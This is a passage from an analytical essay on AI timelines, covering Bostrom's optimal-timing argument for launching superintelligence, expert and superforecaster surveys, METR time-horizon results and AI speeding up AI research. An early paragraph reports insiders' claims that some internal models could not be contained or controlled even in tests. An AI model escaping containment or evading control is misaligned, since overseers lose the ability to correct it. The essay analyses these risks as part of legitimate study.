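Value learning also relies on an AI's own intelligence, but Bostrom wanted the method ready before the intelligence explosion. The plan Christiano describes leaves much of the work until the explosion is under way, and it requires people to trust the AIs that do the work, or at least to be able to check their results.

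Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others said training should stop. A summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), adds that the sources described some models as impossible to contain or control even in internal tests, and that researchers had found no reliable technical solution.

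Two dozen sources are too few to show how common these fears are in companies with thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources are close to the systems, and their account fits Christiano's. It also resembles the situation Bostrom warned about, in which capability arrives before control. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which fits Bostrom's argument that the danger begins when somebody builds the system rather than when they sell it.

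### Bostrom's later views on delay

If work on control lags behind work on AI, an obvious response is to slow AI down. In 2014 Bostrom said that whether to stop building AI was a "somewhat idle" question, because there was no prospect of people stopping. By 2023 he had begun to worry about too much caution. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes a listener's summary of his interview with the website UnHerd, according to which he was afraid that a fearful "herd mentality" would crush AI and destroy humanity's potential.

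In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 percent.

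That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, safety research reduces the risk each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. In the simplest version, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. For a risk that starts at 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

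| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Any risk below 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If research is very slow, waiting gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long. Bostrom also considers discounting of the future, better quality of life and aversion to risk, which change how long to wait but not this general pattern.

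In his 2015 talk, Bostrom spoke of the challenge of "ensuring perfect safety", but in the second row the best policy accepts a 19 percent chance that everyone dies. The main reason for the difference is that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, whereas he ended the talk by imagining people a million years from now looking back on this century. For future generations, a delay of nine years, or even ninety, would matter little compared with avoiding extinction. In a note on the forum version of the paper, he writes that he had planned to analyse that perspective too, and that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. The results are therefore a poor guide for anyone who cares much about people not yet born.

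Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully, typically for months or a few years, because that is when he expects safety research to achieve the most. This fits poorly with the talk's call to solve the control problem in advance, since hurrying to AGI leaves less time to do that. The advice is good only if a pause would in fact bring large safety gains and developers do pause. The mathematician Olle Häggström counts the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

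He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Work could move to military programmes or less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to slow down and use its lead for extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

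Slowing down has become a practical question since 2014. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on the a16z podcast in December 2026 that he favoured a limit on AI's intelligence. He wasn't very confident that humanity would avoid serious trouble if AI began fully improving itself now, according to a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). An essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", sets out what AI legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026). But the pause Bostrom prefers can last only as long as the leader's advantage, which his 2026 paper put at a few months, with no clear leader.

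## How do the dates look in December 2026?

Both of the years Bostrom quoted are still ahead, so nobody can say yet whether they're right. They look more likely to be too late than too early. Recent surveys put harder milestones at roughly the same dates, and AI has surpassed forecasts that experts made only months before. But AI still can't do the work of most professions, and informed people disagree by decades about when it will.

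### What can be scored now

The median respondent in 2012–13 gave a 10 percent chance that HLMI (in that survey, AI that can do most human professions) would exist by 2022. It didn't exist by then or by 2024, the latest of the four groups' 10 percent dates. This is only weak evidence against the forecasts, because someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance expects it not to happen. The four groups' forecasts also don't count as separate misses, since they were all about the same event.

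Each year without HLMI should still push the later dates back a little. Suppose someone in 2013 adopted the survey's medians as their own forecast (10 percent by 2022, 50 percent by 2040, 90 percent by 2075) and drew straight lines between them. They would have given HLMI a 19 percent chance of existing by the end of 2026. Since it doesn't exist, they should rescale the remaining 81 percent to 100 percent. If the absence of HLMI were the only news since 2013, this would move their 50 percent date from 2040 to about 2048. Anyone who still says 2040 or earlier is relying on the progress AI has made since 2013.

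Respondents were worse at predicting where that progress would come from. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could pick as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent. Artificial neural networks got 39.6 percent, faster hardware 37.3 percent and large datasets 35.5 percent. Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on large datasets with fast hardware, and cognitive science has played a much smaller part.

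The ranking isn't as bad as it looks, since only about 14 responses separated cognitive science from neural networks. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software, was a worse choice, and it has played no part in the advances since. It was chosen by 46 percent of respondents from the AGI conferences, the group with the earliest dates, and by none of the most-cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the years they gave, so a mistake about the approach doesn't make the date wrong. But the lack of correlation does suggest that the dates didn't come from a detailed picture of how AI would develop.

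### Later surveys

Researchers have asked similar questions several times since 2013, but never with the same definition. Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals in 2022 and 2023 and compared the answers with those from a similar 2016 survey. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions computer scientists, economists, policy specialists, people in the AI industry, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave their dates before a small meeting for people in that field.

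| Asked | Respondents | Milestone | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | All four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | AI authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | AI authors | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI authors | The same | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI authors | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
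| February 2026 | AI safety leaders | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

"Every task" is a far stricter standard than "most professions", so the move from 2040 to 2061 doesn't mean that experts lost confidence between 2013 and 2016. The move from 2060 to 2047 is more informative because the question stayed the same. The date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

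Grace and colleagues' results also depended on how they asked the question. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, as Müller and Bostrom had done, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, answers to the first version put even odds of AI being able to do every task at 2040, and answers to the second put them at 2057. The 2047 in the table combines the two. The version closest to the 2012–13 method therefore produced the same year Bostrom had quoted, but for a much harder milestone.

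The figure of 2116 is harder to explain. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the hardest cases. Such a large gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single year.

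Selection probably explains much of the gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and those who did might not have been invited to the safety leaders' meeting. Definitions can't explain the gap. The safety leaders' milestone includes manual jobs, which LEAP's leaves out, yet the latest year any of the 59 leaders gave was 2045. The LEAP panel is broader, so it is the better guide to expert opinion in general, though its forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate.

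### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP's date needs some work before anyone can compare it with Bostrom's. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains, panelists first gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100. They then assumed that it would, and named the years. The median expert gave 80 percent for the first answer. Multiplying the later answers by 0.8 gives the overall chances:

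| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, halfway between the values in the last two rows. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, which may come from different people, and assumes the chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065.

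The question also depends on opinion, because AGI counts as existing only once more than half of the panelists agree that it does. If they are slow to agree, the date will be later than the arrival of the technology. An earlier LEAP question had a worse problem. It asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), rightly criticised this. Someone can be sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid progress" without giving rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The AGI question avoids that mistake by asking directly how likely a majority is.

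### Do experts run late?

If the panel tends to underestimate AI, its date of 2057 is probably too late as well. We can already compare two of the panel's forecasts with what happened.

The first concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Pessimists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years, and some thought the rest needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond current AI. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving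 one within "a year or year and a half".

Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, but a different company solved the problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that part of the fluid moves infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agents built on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. That strategy stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions to produce a blowup, but it needed an outside force too irregular for the prize problem. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

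The experts may still turn out to be technically right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains that the question follows the Clay Institute's rules. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so the Navier–Stokes proof can't count before September 2028. It took seven years to accept the one earlier solution. Mayland therefore gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030.

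This excuse is weak. A panelist who took the two-year rule seriously would have given 2027 a probability close to zero, as Mayland did, but the median expert gave it 10 percent. Many of them seem to have answered the simpler question of when AI would find a proof. If so, AI did within about a year what they had thought only 20 percent likely within five. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 20 percent chance do happen, but other forecasters were surprised too. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 17 people were predicting when an AI working independently would solve one of these problems and get the proof into a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, their median prediction was December 2035.

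The panel also forecast the length of task that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed four times out of five. When LEAP asked in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

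The experts also gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the horizon would go from three hours to eight by early 2027. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, at which the horizon would have reached eight hours in October 2026. Both dates are extrapolations, but the forecasts would look late even if progress slowed considerably.

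Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had the same experience. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the 50 percent horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by December. By early March it had reached an estimated 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to test such a capable model properly.

Experts' forecasts aren't always too late. Grace and colleagues found that the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 milestones in all their surveys had moved later since 2016. The recent misses also come from mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model by trial and error on a huge scale. AI has advanced fastest in this kind of work. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many in which results are harder to check, so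 it would be a mistake to move the 2057 date earlier by the full amount of these errors. Still, the panel answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, and would probably name an earlier year today.

### What AI still can't do

Even in software, success on METR's tests overstates what AI can do in a job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its tasks to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, whereas most professionals have known their colleagues, clients and systems for years. The tasks are also better specified than most real work, and a program scores them. The difference seems to be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80 percent reliability,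 the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a reason not to use METR's measure to predict when HLMI will arrive, but it doesn't make the LEAP panelists' forecasts any more accurate, because they were forecasting that measure itself.

Judgment is another weakness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

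The best models are also still inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of the question. Most of the errors were in visual perception. Small error rates add up over a working day. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only 74 percent of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors. People make mistakes too, and the 2012–13 definition requires only the performance of a typical human.

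The largest gap is probably physical work. In LEAP's 2025 survey, the median forecast was that half the panel would still call embodiment, the ability to act in the physical world, a serious limitation of AI at the end of 2030. One roboticist on the panel thought many AI researchers underestimated the problem, given how little data robots have to learn from. One of the safety leaders said that leaving out physical jobs would make their date only one to three years earlier.

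How much this matters for Bostrom's dates depends on what "most" means in the survey's definition. A machine that could do all office work but couldn't cook, nurse or lay bricks might meet the definition if one counts the professions on a list, because many of them are specialised desk jobs, but might fail it if one counts the people who work in them. On stage, Bostrom said "almost any job", and AI that can't do manual work clearly falls short of that.

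### What people expected in late 2026

Several prominent people now expect AGI well before 2040. Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's term means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a lower bar than Hassabis's. Both men work for a company that sells AI, so they have an interest in making it look promising, though Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems proved more accurate than the LEAP experts' median forecast.

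The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who sells no AI model, moved in the same direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he abandoned his earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. Ege Erdil remains more cautious. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median for full automation was 2040. Even his forecast gives the same year as Bostrom's survey, and full automation is a more demanding milestone than the one in the survey.

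Bostrom has been less willing to name a year. He used to suspect that the survey's medians were too early, and little has happened to support that except that human-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived. The waiting times in his 2026 paper start once somebody could launch a superintelligence, so they are not a forecast of when that will be.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main cause. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.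 Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The word "naive" matters because the acceleration compounds only if each generation of models contributes more to research than the last. Research includes choosing which questions to pursue and recognising a good answer, as well as writing code. Models are still weak at choosing questions and judging answers, and can't yet design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. If they improve at this as quickly as they did at mathematics, 2040 will look like a very late estimate for human-level AI.
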